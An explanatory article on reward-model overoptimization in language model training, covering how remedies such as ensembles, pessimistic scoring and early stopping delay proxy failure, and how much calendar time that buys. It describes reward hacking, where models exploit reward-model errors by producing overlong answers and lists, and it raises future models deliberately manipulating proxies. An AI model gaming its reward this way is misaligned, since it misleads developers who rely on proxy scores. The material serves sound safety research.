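# Delaying the failure of AI training proxies instead of preventing it: when bought time is enough

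## What it means to delay a proxy's failure

In machine learning, a *proxy* is a score that developers use to train or select an AI system because they cannot measure what they want directly. The *true goal* is what the people using the system want, and the proxy only approximates it. People relied on proxies long before AI. Schools track test scores in place of education, and governments track gross domestic product in place of welfare. According to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

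The amount of damage depends on *optimization pressure*, which is how hard developers push a system towards a high proxy score. Light pressure usually serves the true goal, but heavy pressure often harms it. Many known remedies let developers push harder before the harm begins but don't prevent it, and AI researchers disagree about whether this delay is worth anything.

### A language model and its reward model

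Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give helpful, accurate answers. Judging an answer takes a careful human reader, and training requires far more judgements than people can supply. Developers therefore train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, as OpenAI describes in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law. This *reward model* gives any answer a numerical score, and that score is the proxy.

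The simplest way to raise the proxy's score is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to the same question and the developers keep the one with the highest score. The number n is called the *search budget*. At OpenAI, people clearly preferred the answers produced with a budget of only four. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, in many small steps, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For both methods, researchers measure the pressure as a distance from the starting model, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats (the unit of KL distance) before performance on the true goal began to fall. Best-of-n increases the distance slowly and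 would need about 60,000 answers per question to get that far.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well a language model meets the true goal as it is optimized against a proxy. Human verdicts cost too much for an experiment of this size, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its verdicts as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against these proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

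At first the two scores rise together. The gold score then lags, peaks and falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The peak marks *proxy divergence*, the point at which raising the proxy score stops helping the true goal or starts to harm it. The decline is usually called overoptimization or reward hacking. A developer who watches only the proxy score sees steady progress. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores and made the decline more gradual, but didn't prevent it.

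Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in true quality to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to reward length, and heavy optimization then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Ordinary random noise in the proxy would not cause such a fall. The highest-scoring answer would owe part of its score to luck, so the real gain would be smaller than the score indicated, but it would still be a gain.

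*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same hump in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. All these experiments use another model to measure true quality, in this case GPT-4. Human judges can also prefer answers that only appear to match what they want, and Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out this further gap. A proxy in real use may therefore fail earlier than these curves suggest.

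### Remedies that delay and remedies that prevent

A *delaying remedy* lets a proxy withstand more optimization pressure, but the proxy still fails beyond some level. A *preventing remedy* keeps the proxy and the true goal from diverging under any amount of pressure. In the chatbot example, a delaying remedy makes performance on the true goal peak later before it falls, while a preventing remedy stops it from falling at all.

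An *evaluator ensemble* combines the scores of several models into a single proxy. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model tends to score badly with the rest. The ensemble can't catch *shared error*, a mistake that all its models make on the same answer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tuned chat assistants against ensembles of five reward models and still got too many formulaic answers, because the reward models erred in similar ways.

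Pessimistic scoring lowers an answer's score when its quality is uncertain. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried two versions. One takes the lowest score from five reward models, and the other takes their average score minus a penalty that grows as the scores diverge. A plain average protects less well, since a single score that is far too high can raise it.

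To keep a language model close to the starting model, developers lower its score as its KL distance from that model grows, or they cap the distance. The language model then keeps giving answers similar to its earlier ones, which the reward model usually scores most reliably. This does not correct the reward model's errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out.

Early stopping ends optimization before the proxy is expected to diverge from the true goal, so someone has to know when that will happen. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth objects that people often cannot tell whether progress toward the true goal is rising or falling, and that the damage may show only later.

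Retraining the proxy means collecting new judgements of the answers the language model now gives and fitting a new reward model to them. Optimization then resumes against a proxy that covers such answers. Neth describes the general idea as a chain of "locally valid" proxies, each sound near the state where it begins. The method fails if nobody can measure what the last proxy left out.

Ensembles, pessimism and retraining can push the point of divergence outward, while a KL penalty or early stopping mostly leaves that point in place and keeps the system from reaching it. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved, whatever the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early, though they suspected that other training settings might give a different result. In reinforcement learning with a single reward model, Coste and colleagues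 needed a penalty twenty times as large as with a pessimistic ensemble to keep the gold score from falling, and the larger penalty reduced performance considerably. The ensemble still needed some penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends combining the approaches because reducing the pressure does not repair an unreliable score, and a reshaped score still fails under enough pressure.

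Preventing a proxy's failure requires much more of the proxy than delaying it does. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that a nontrivial proxy is safe from exploitation only if it ranks policies (the possible ways for the system to behave) in the same order as the true goal. Developers who could build such a proxy would already have solved the problem that led them to use one.

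Some papers prove weaker guarantees. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-n sampling leads to reward hacking when the search budget is large, and gives a pessimistic method of selecting answers whose results do not get worse as the budget grows. This method comes closest to preventing failure, but its guarantee concerns the search budget and depends on the assumptions of a formal model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that another form of pessimism helps in a setting it describes as a simplified abstraction, not a realistic model of language.

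Experiments alone cannot show that a remedy prevents a proxy's failure, because a remedy that only delays the failure looks the same until the failure comes. Coste and colleagues report that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, but their computing resources limited them to 12,500 answers per question. Overoptimization might appear at 50,000 answers or never, and the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found are a reason to expect it at some point. Until someone has a proof that covers real systems, it seems prudent to treat every remedy of this sort as a delay.

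### The dispute over delay

Critics of delay argue that a strong enough optimizer will find any flaw left in the proxy, so moving the flaw out of reach of today's systems doesn't protect against later ones. They often apply the *security mindset* to AI, presuming that a design is flawed until it has withstood a determined search for its flaws. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* explains this approach at length. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe when it pursues virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Designers can patch each failure they identify, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the same three researchers interpret catastrophe as an AI agent's undoing of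 benefits that past human activity produced. If a delay ends that way, the good years before it do little to make up for the loss.

The case for delay starts from the same curve, on which the proxy is useful until the point of divergence. The proxy only has to last until something better exists. That could be a better method of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want, and it might come out of *AI-assisted alignment research*, in which AI systems do a large part of the work. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with an imperfect objective can improve on the state of affairs before its deployment, provided that its designers constrain its capabilities by the right amount. A proxy that is bound to fail eventually may still last as long as it is needed, because theorems about eventual failure don't establish when it will happen. Neth, building on work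 by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, shows that maximizing a proxy under limited resources drives everything the proxy omits to its lowest possible level, but adds that this holds in the long run and that nothing is known about how fast it happens.

Opponents and defenders of delay can both accept every measurement so far, because they disagree about what happens beyond the measured range. Gao and colleagues warn that their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their trends may break down once AI systems can. Opponents expect that breakdown to erase any margin a remedy had gained, while defenders hope to have replaced the proxy by then.

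### Bought time

Defenders of delaying a proxy's failure hope to gain calendar time. This *bought time* runs from when the proxy would have failed without a remedy to when it fails with one. Suppose a reward model fails at a search budget of 1,000 answers, and an ensemble raises the limit to 4,000. The bought time is however long developers take to increase their search budget from 1,000 to 4,000.

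Slower AI development gains time by another route. The proxy stays as weak as before, but the pressure on it grows more slowly. A month gained either way serves the same end, because it gives researchers a month longer to find something better, and the two add to each other: a sturdier proxy lasts longest where pressure grows slowest. They call for different evidence, though. Experiments on reward models can show how sturdy a proxy is, while the pace of development depends on competition, money and law. The questions that follow are mainly about sturdier proxies, with the pace of development as one of the inputs. Anyone who judges a delaying remedy has to ask:

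- How much more optimization pressure does the remedy allow, and up to what level has anyone tested it?
- How long will developers take to use up that allowance?
- Does the allowance hold against an optimizer much stronger than those in the tests, or does such an optimizer go straight to the remaining flaw?
- How soon could better alignment methods arrive, with or without AI systems doing the research?
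- If AI systems do much of that research, can people trust the results, given that developers trained those systems on proxies too?
- When the proxy does fail, will anyone notice in time, will people survive the failure, and can a further remedy postpone it again?
- Taking all this together, is the bought time longer than the wait for something better, with enough margin for error in both estimates?

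## Measuring how much more optimization a remedy allows

To measure what a remedy adds, researchers plot performance on the true goal against optimization pressure, with and without the remedy, and compare where the two curves peak. Gao and colleagues found formulas for such curves. They write d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting model and set that model's gold score to zero. In best-of-n sampling the gold score follows

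d(α − βd)

and in reinforcement learning it follows

d(α − β log d),

where log is the natural logarithm. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy and on the method of optimization, and researchers estimate them by fitting the curve to measured scores. Roughly, α reflects how much optimization gains at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into that gain. The second formula breaks down very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

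### Where the peak lies

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the selected answers are no better than the starting model's. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to the starting model's score at about 2.7 times that distance.

In both cases, the ratio of α to β determines where the peak is. A remedy that raises α or lowers β moves the peak outward, but only a remedy that brings β to zero removes the peak and prevents divergence. Larger reward models didn't bring β to zero in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size of reward model, so a larger model helped only by changing β.

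Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The best-of-n curve then peaks at d = 2, a KL distance of 4 nats. Since the KL distance for a search budget of n is log n − (n − 1)/n, the peak corresponds to about 150 answers per question. If a remedy cuts β by a fifth, to 0.2, the peak moves to d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Developers can then search more than nine times as many answers before reaching the peak, but the gold score there rises by only a quarter, from 1 to 1.25. A claim about how much more optimization a remedy allows therefore means little unless it states the unit.

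A KL distance also means little unless we know which optimization method produced it. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n sampling to get the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL distance to compare the two methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the new scores well when they extended the experiment to 60,000. That is sixty times as many answers, although d grew only from about 2.4 to 3.2. They also optimized two language models, of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy, and the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance. This suggests that the amount of optimization allowed depends mostly on the proxy and not on the model being trained, but two model sizes are weak evidence.

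The fitted peaks are probably too optimistic. Reward models tend to resemble each other, so a gold model may share some of the proxy's mistakes, and the measurements would then miss them. Gao and colleagues therefore regard their measurements as a lower bound on overoptimization, and expect the underestimate to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

### What ensembles achieved in experiments

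In 2023 two groups tested how far an evaluator ensemble moves the peak. Coste and colleagues rebuilt the gold-model experiment with openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model was the gold judge, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote the answers, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so they repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

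In best-of-n sampling with proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over a typical single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the five scores still led to overoptimization, while the two pessimistic rules did not. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five ensemble members, and using an ensemble added to the benefit of larger proxies or more data.

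In reinforcement learning, where the pessimistic rules also needed a KL penalty, some runs passed a distance of 150 nats, while the best-of-n runs ended at about 8.4. The comparison is loose because the two methods use distance differently, but it fits the suspicion that the best-of-n curves stopped before reaching their peak.

Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Accuracy on ordinary test data varied little among the 25, with a standard deviation that never exceeded 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

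Ensembles with varied pretraining did better than those with shared pretraining. On a summarization task, a larger reward model compared the selected answers with the starting model's. The selected answers scored higher in 90% of comparisons when chosen by an ensemble with varied pretraining, 87.3% when chosen by one with shared pretraining, and 85.3% when chosen by a single reward model. Coste and colleagues reached the more hopeful conclusion even though they had tested shared pretraining, the weaker ensemble design by this measure. Eisenstein and colleagues used labels from people instead of a gold model. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the larger model's scores fell while the proxy's rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles with varied pretraining.

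Even with varied pretraining, all five ensemble members shared some errors. About 8% of answers in the reward models' helpfulness training data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the trained model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the proxy rewarded summary quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they got shorter and left out numbers, because a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

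Later work indicates that judges from different model families share errors too. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) cite 2025 papers by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues that document such correlated failures. They also cite Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), whose title gives its result. In their own test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and panels of up to five judges picked one. On the 120 problems held back for the final test, panels of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (uncertainty interval 0.3 to 5.8). The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so this is weak evidence about stronger models.

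No way of combining the five scores clearly beat the plain average in that test, and Eisenstein and colleagues also found the average at or near the top. But their best-of-n comparisons used at most 64 answers, and Afrin and Shihab's used at most 32. Coste and colleagues saw the average fail in runs that went up to 12,500 answers. The studies differ in other ways, but pessimistic scoring may well help only with more answers than the smaller tests used.

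### Why agreement cannot reveal shared error

An ensemble's agreement on an answer can look reassuring. To see why it proves little, write each judge's score as the true quality plus an error, and split the error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that is peculiar to one judge. If these parts are independent, the average of J judges has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the judges' scores for the same answer, is (J − 1)/J times Var(u). The shared part c doesn't affect this variance because it moves every score by the same amount. Penalizing disagreement therefore does not protect against shared error, and neither does taking the lowest score when every score is too high.

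Afrin and Shihab prove that no cleverer statistic would help. If all five judges overrate lists by one point, their scores are the same as if lists really were one point better and the judges were right. Anything computed from the scores alone is therefore the same in both cases. Telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as an answer key or careful human readers.

Outside measures have errors too. Random noise in an outside measure looks exactly like an error that all the judges share, so it makes an ensemble appear worse than it is. An outside measure that repeats the judges' mistake makes the ensemble appear better than it is. Two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve the first problem, because their noise cancels when researchers compare them, but good pairs are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two judges from different model families. The correlation between the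 judges' rankings was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended requests, so at least one judge must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended requests.

### A guaranteed search budget

Shared error also limits how far an ensemble can raise the search budget, and Afrin and Shihab give a bound from which the limit follows. Let K be the search budget, and let *overstatement* be the amount by which the ensemble's average score for the chosen answer exceeds its true quality. The expected overstatement is at most

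b + √(2v log K).

The constant b is an error that is the same for all answers to a question, so it doesn't affect which answer wins. The number v measures the spread of the remaining error in the ensemble's average score. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance.

The proof bounds the largest error among all K answers, since the chosen answer's error can't exceed it. The main assumption is that large errors are very rare, meaning that for an error z and any positive number λ, the expected value of exp(λz) is at most exp(λ²v/2). Summing this limit over the K answers and taking logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. That expression is smallest when λ = √(2 log K/v), where it equals √(2v log K). The answers need not be independent. A similar argument shows that the chosen answer falls short of the best of the K answers by at most 2√(2v log K)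 on average.

If a developer tolerates a fixed overstatement T beyond the constant b, the guarantee holds as long as log K is at most T²/(2v). Halving v therefore doubles the logarithm of the allowed budget, which squares the budget.

An ensemble lowers v by averaging. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ between pairs, they reduce the variance as much as a smaller number of independent judges would. This number is the *effective ensemble size*,

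J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

When v shrinks in proportion to the variance, the ensemble's guaranteed budget equals the single judge's budget raised to the power of the ensemble's effective size.

Take a single judge whose guarantee covers 100 answers, and add four more with an error correlation of 0.5. The effective size is 5/3, and 100 to the power of 5/3 is about 2,150. Further judges help less and less, because the effective size never exceeds 1/ρ, here 2. No number of such judges can raise the guaranteed budget above 100², or 10,000. The outcome depends heavily on the correlation:

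| Error correlation | Effective size of five judges | Guaranteed budget with five judges | Limit with any number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 billion | none |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2,150 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 320 | 460 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 150 | 170 |

Afrin and Shihab measured an effective size of about 1.5 for panels of four real judges. At that size, a guaranteed budget of 100 grows to 1,000. They measured the judges' errors against another learned judge, whose own noise may have made the panels look less diverse than they were.

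These budgets are guarantees that hold under certain assumptions. None is an observed breaking point, and real ensembles may last longer. In simulations with normally distributed errors, across 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and budget, average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and average quality loss never exceeded 12% of its bound. Overstatement can also exceed the tolerance while the chosen answers are still improving.

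Real ensembles may also fail sooner, because the guarantee's assumptions may not hold. One assumption is that the answers come from the same kind of source as those the researchers used to estimate the judges' errors. Reinforcement learning keeps changing that source, so the guarantee does not cover reinforcement learning without further proof. The average correlation between pairs of judges also does not determine how often all of them fail on the same answer, as Chen (2026) showed for panels that vote. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a real ensemble with a related bound that assumes less about extreme errors. Their 80 pairs of test answers gave a valid but useless certificate, and a useful one would have needed roughly 100,000 pairs.

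### Light and heavy tails

The finite-search bound assumes that large errors are very rare. Where they are more common, strong optimization can undo all the gains from weaker optimization. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a mathematical post on the forum LessWrong, explains the difference with a simple model in which the proxy score is the true value V plus an independent error X. The result of selecting for a very high proxy score depends on the *tails* of the distributions of V and X, meaning how fast the probability of extreme values falls.

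A normal distribution has light tails. Fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. Because each further standard deviation is harder to reach than the last, a very high proxy score most likely combines a fairly high true value with a fairly high error. True value keeps rising with the proxy score, though more slowly than the score itself.

When errors are heavy-tailed, one that is already huge can easily be even larger. If the error's tail is heavy enough and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, the highest totals come almost entirely from error. As selection gets stronger, expected true value first rises, then falls back towards its average without selection.

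At least within the model, a remedy prevents the collapse if it makes heavy-tailed errors light-tailed, and only delays it if it makes the errors smaller but leaves them heavy-tailed. Averaging a fixed number of judges only delays the collapse, because one judge's enormous error can still dominate the average. A commenter on the post points out that averaging enough truly independent evaluations would smooth out heavy tails, but considers such independence very hard to achieve. Taking the lowest score protects better, because every judge would have to make an enormous error on the same answer, though this can happen when judges share errors.

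The model leaves out the more harmful cases, in which optimizing a proxy makes things worse than they were at the start. It assumes that error is independent of true value, and under that assumption selection can never do worse on average than a random choice. If error and true value are related, selection can do worse even when the evaluator is unbiased. According to the post, such a relation is likely in practice, because ambitious plans tend to vary more in value and are also harder to evaluate.

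Mild independent noise cannot explain the fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. The proof assumes that true quality is normally distributed and that the noise is either normal or very small, so either the noise had a different distribution or the proxy failed in some other way. Lists and overlong summaries became more common, which suggests that the proxy made systematic mistakes that light-tailed noise alone would not correct.

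### Stopping early and what it costs

Developers who can't remove the peak may be able to stop training before it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) work out when to stop in small simulated environments such as grids, where an agent moves between a limited number of states. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and every reward function corresponds to a direction in it.

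Optimization moves the policy in the proxy's direction. Inside the solid, this also increases the true reward if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go further that way, so it turns and follows the face, which may lower the true reward. Each later face forces another turn that may do the same. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

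The only outside knowledge the stopping rule needs is an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Optimization stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. Until then, performance has not started to fall under any reward function within θ of the proxy. The rule prevented decline in every experiment, as the proof implies.

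On average, the stopping rule gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses this much because it halts as soon as a single candidate for the true reward would begin to fall, even though most other candidates would still rise. The guarantee also depends on the estimate of θ. If the real angle is larger than estimated, the result can in the worst case be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expensive expert judgements of the true reward, which again requires information from outside the proxy.

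### Proxies that leave something out

All these remedies address proxies that measure the right thing inaccurately. A proxy can also omit something people care about, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) argue that optimizing it then ends in harm. In their model, true utility depends on several features of the world, such as happiness and beauty, but the proxy includes only some of them. Full optimization drives the rest to their minimum.

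Whether that is harmful depends on what happens to true utility, and Neth finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument on this point inadequate. They rely on a condition called compactness, which says roughly that nobody can keep lowering some features for the benefit of others without eventually running out of resources or pushing true utility below any given level. They prove that under this condition full optimization drives true utility arbitrarily low, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

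That proviso is the weak point, as Neth's example shows. The true utility is the sum of two nonnegative features, x and y, and resources allow any combination where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The proxy counts only x, so full optimization ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if both features start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why optimization harms one world and benefits the other.

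Neth also considers compactness too strict because it excludes any true utility that has a lowest possible value, and proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two other conditions. The weaker one is that the best achievable state keeps at least one feature the proxy omits above its minimum. Fully optimizing the proxy then misses that state. The stronger one is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today's. Full optimization then leaves people worse off than before.

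In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a reader objects that the model excludes improvements that require no tradeoff. Someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason could move to the bed and be better off without giving anything up, but in the model every gain in one feature uses resources that another could have had. A second commenter replies that in reality any change requires giving something up. The objection matters most in the early stages, when there is a lot of waste and a proxy can improve many things at once. It matters less once the easy gains are gone, which is the stage the theorem describes.

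Neth's stronger condition is the most useful of these for judging a delay. Adding a feature to a proxy does not fix it if an omitted feature still meets that condition. But an incomplete proxy can still lead to a tolerable final state. In Neth's second example, if the optimizer leaves y alone until it needs the resources, true utility rises from 4 to 6 and then falls to 4.25. The proxy diverges from the true goal, but the final state is still no worse than the first.

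### Testing a remedy

A test of a remedy should go well past the pressure its users expect to apply. In best-of-n sampling this takes many answers, because d grows slowly. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 answers raises d only from about 2.4 to 2.9. In the invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers. A test that stopped at 150 answers would show a score of 1.2 and no decline. Even at 14,000 answers, ten times as many as at the peak, the score falls only to about 1.21, and measurement noise could easily hide a drop that small.

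A curve that has not peaked puts an upper limit on β but does not show that β is zero. Coste and colleagues saw no peak for their pessimistic ensembles up to d = 2.9. If the best-of-n formula also holds for ensembles, β was below about 0.17 times α. Researchers can make such limits explicit by reporting the range of β that fits their measurements and the earliest peak that range allows.

The computing required limits how far best-of-n sampling can test a remedy. Writing and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 questions took Coste and colleagues about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Ten times as many answers would need roughly ten times the computing but extend the distance d by only about 13%. Reinforcement learning reaches much greater distances and often exposes failures that best-of-n sampling misses, so a remedy meant for training needs to be tested in training.

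Accuracy on ordinary test data can't replace either test. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal test error withstand optimization equally well, but the 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues studied had nearly equal accuracy and still chose different answers. Afrin and Shihab report that Landesberg (2026) found a related problem on 5,000 chatbot prompts. A judge's overall agreement with the correct labels made it look much better than it was at choosing among answers to the same prompt.

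The measure of true quality has to come from outside the ensemble, preferably from people or an exact check. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their trained models with a reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and also with the language model PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data. The PaLM 2 scores showed more reward hacking. Simple counts of length, lists or copied text also help, because a sudden change in any of them can expose an error that all the judges share.

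For planning, the safest figure is the highest optimization pressure at which a measure independent of the proxy still improved, reported with its unit and the optimization method. Any allowance beyond that point is a forecast from the fitted curve.

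## Turning extra optimization into calendar time

Extra room for optimization lasts only until developers use it up. If a remedy lets a proxy withstand F times as much optimization pressure, and developers increase the pressure g-fold every year, the remedy buys

log F / log g

years. Without the remedy, the proxy fails when the pressure reaches some level L. With it, the proxy fails at F times L. The bought time is the time t that the pressure takes to grow from L to FL, so g^t must equal F. Today's pressure determines when the bought time begins but not how long it lasts.

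In the earlier example, an ensemble of five judges raised the guaranteed search budget from 100 answers to about 2,150, so F is about 21.5. If developers increase their search budget fivefold a year, the ensemble adds 1.9 years. If they increase it tenfold a year, it adds 1.3 years.

Because the formula uses logarithms, making a proxy sturdier adds time slowly. At fivefold annual growth, each doubling of F adds about five months, however large F already is. Doubling the ensemble's 1.9 years would require an F of about 460. Slowing growth from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year would also double the time, without changing the proxy.

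The correlation between the judges' errors makes a large difference. For five judges and an original budget of 100 answers, the guarantee gives these times:

| Error correlation | Extra optimization (F) | Bought time at fivefold growth | Bought time at tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.5 | 21.5 | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.75 | 3.2 | 9 months | 6 months |
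| 0.9 | 1.5 | 3 months | 2 months |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding judges can delay failure by at most 2.9 years if optimization grows fivefold a year. The real panels that Afrin and Shihab measured would increase an optimization budget of 100 about tenfold, which would delay failure by 1.4 years.

F and g must be in the same unit. In the invented example where a remedy moves the peak from about 150 answers to about 1,400, the search budget grows 9.5-fold, but the KL distance grows only 1.6-fold, from 4 to 6.25 nats. Combining that 1.6 with fivefold yearly growth in search budget gives about three months, but the correct answer is 1.4 years. The calculation in KL distance divides the extra nats by the nats added each year. In best-of-n sampling, fivefold yearly growth in the search budget adds about 1.6 nats a year, so the extra 2.25 nats last 1.4 years.

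### Search budget and training compute

The fivefold rate comes from data on training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Nobody has shown that search budgets grow at the same rate, so using it here is an assumption.

Optimization pressure on the proxy may well grow more slowly than compute. A company can spend five times as much compute by training a model five times as large, while still sampling the same number of answers per question. Size alone probably adds little pressure, judging from the two language models that Gao and colleagues compared. Companies also spend much of their compute on pretraining, when a model learns to predict text and no reward model is involved. And if they spend more on reinforcement learning but spread it over more kinds of questions, the pressure on any one part of the proxy may hardly change. On the other hand, more efficient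 training methods could make the pressure grow faster than compute.

To replace the assumption, a developer would have to record the optimization pressure behind each new model. The records would include the number of answers sampled per question, the distance between the trained model and its starting point, and the dates of any proxy retraining, which partly resets the pressure. A few generations of these records would give g. To find F, the developer would train with and without the remedy, using the same method, and note where an outside measure of quality starts to fall in each run.

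### How fast optimization grows

Without such records, outsiders must rely on published growth rates. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organization Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold, which corresponds to 2.2 years for the ensemble at the slower rate and 1.7 years at the faster one.

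Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023. A company that kept its budget and model size constant could increase its search only about 1.5-fold each year, and the ensemble would then delay failure by 7.7 years.

Growth in training compute may also slow. Companies have lengthened their training runs by about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI calculates that runs will reach nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. If run length stopped growing and nothing replaced it, fivefold growth would become about 3.6-fold, and the ensemble would delay failure by 2.4 years. Companies could compensate by using more chips at once, but the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, and the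 leading companies outpace it by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may depend much more closely on total chip production.

Compute for reinforcement learning grew far faster for a while because it started small. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 four months after o1 and apparently used ten times as much of it. At that pace, compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, and the ensemble would delay failure by only about five months. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the pace could not last, because once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of all training compute, it can grow no faster than the total. DeepSeek, which disclosed more than most companies, had already used about a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1 model as on pretraining, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI thought the slowdown might come within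 about a year.

Ord also expects these increases to become impractical soon in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He estimates that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the improvement from using 100 times as much compute when the model runs. If optimization pressure depends on how much a model improves rather than on compute, growth in reinforcement learning compute overstates the growth in pressure. But Ord expects most further gains to come from models reasoning for longer when they run. Developers who use that extra compute for best-of-n sampling also put pressure on the proxy, and training compute figures don't include this pressure.

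*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, using a larger task set called Time Horizon 1.1, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would be about 17-fold growth a year. METR corrected an error in its measurements that March, so the recent rate is less certain than it looks.

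Each growth rate gives a different bought time for the same ensemble:

| What grows | Growth per year | Bought time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | 7.7 years |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 3.3 years |
| Task length, original estimate | 3.3-fold | 2.6 years |
| Training compute | fivefold | 1.9 years |
| Task length since 2024 | 17-fold | 1.1 years |
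| Reinforcement learning compute, at the pace from o1 to o3 | 1,000-fold | 5 months |

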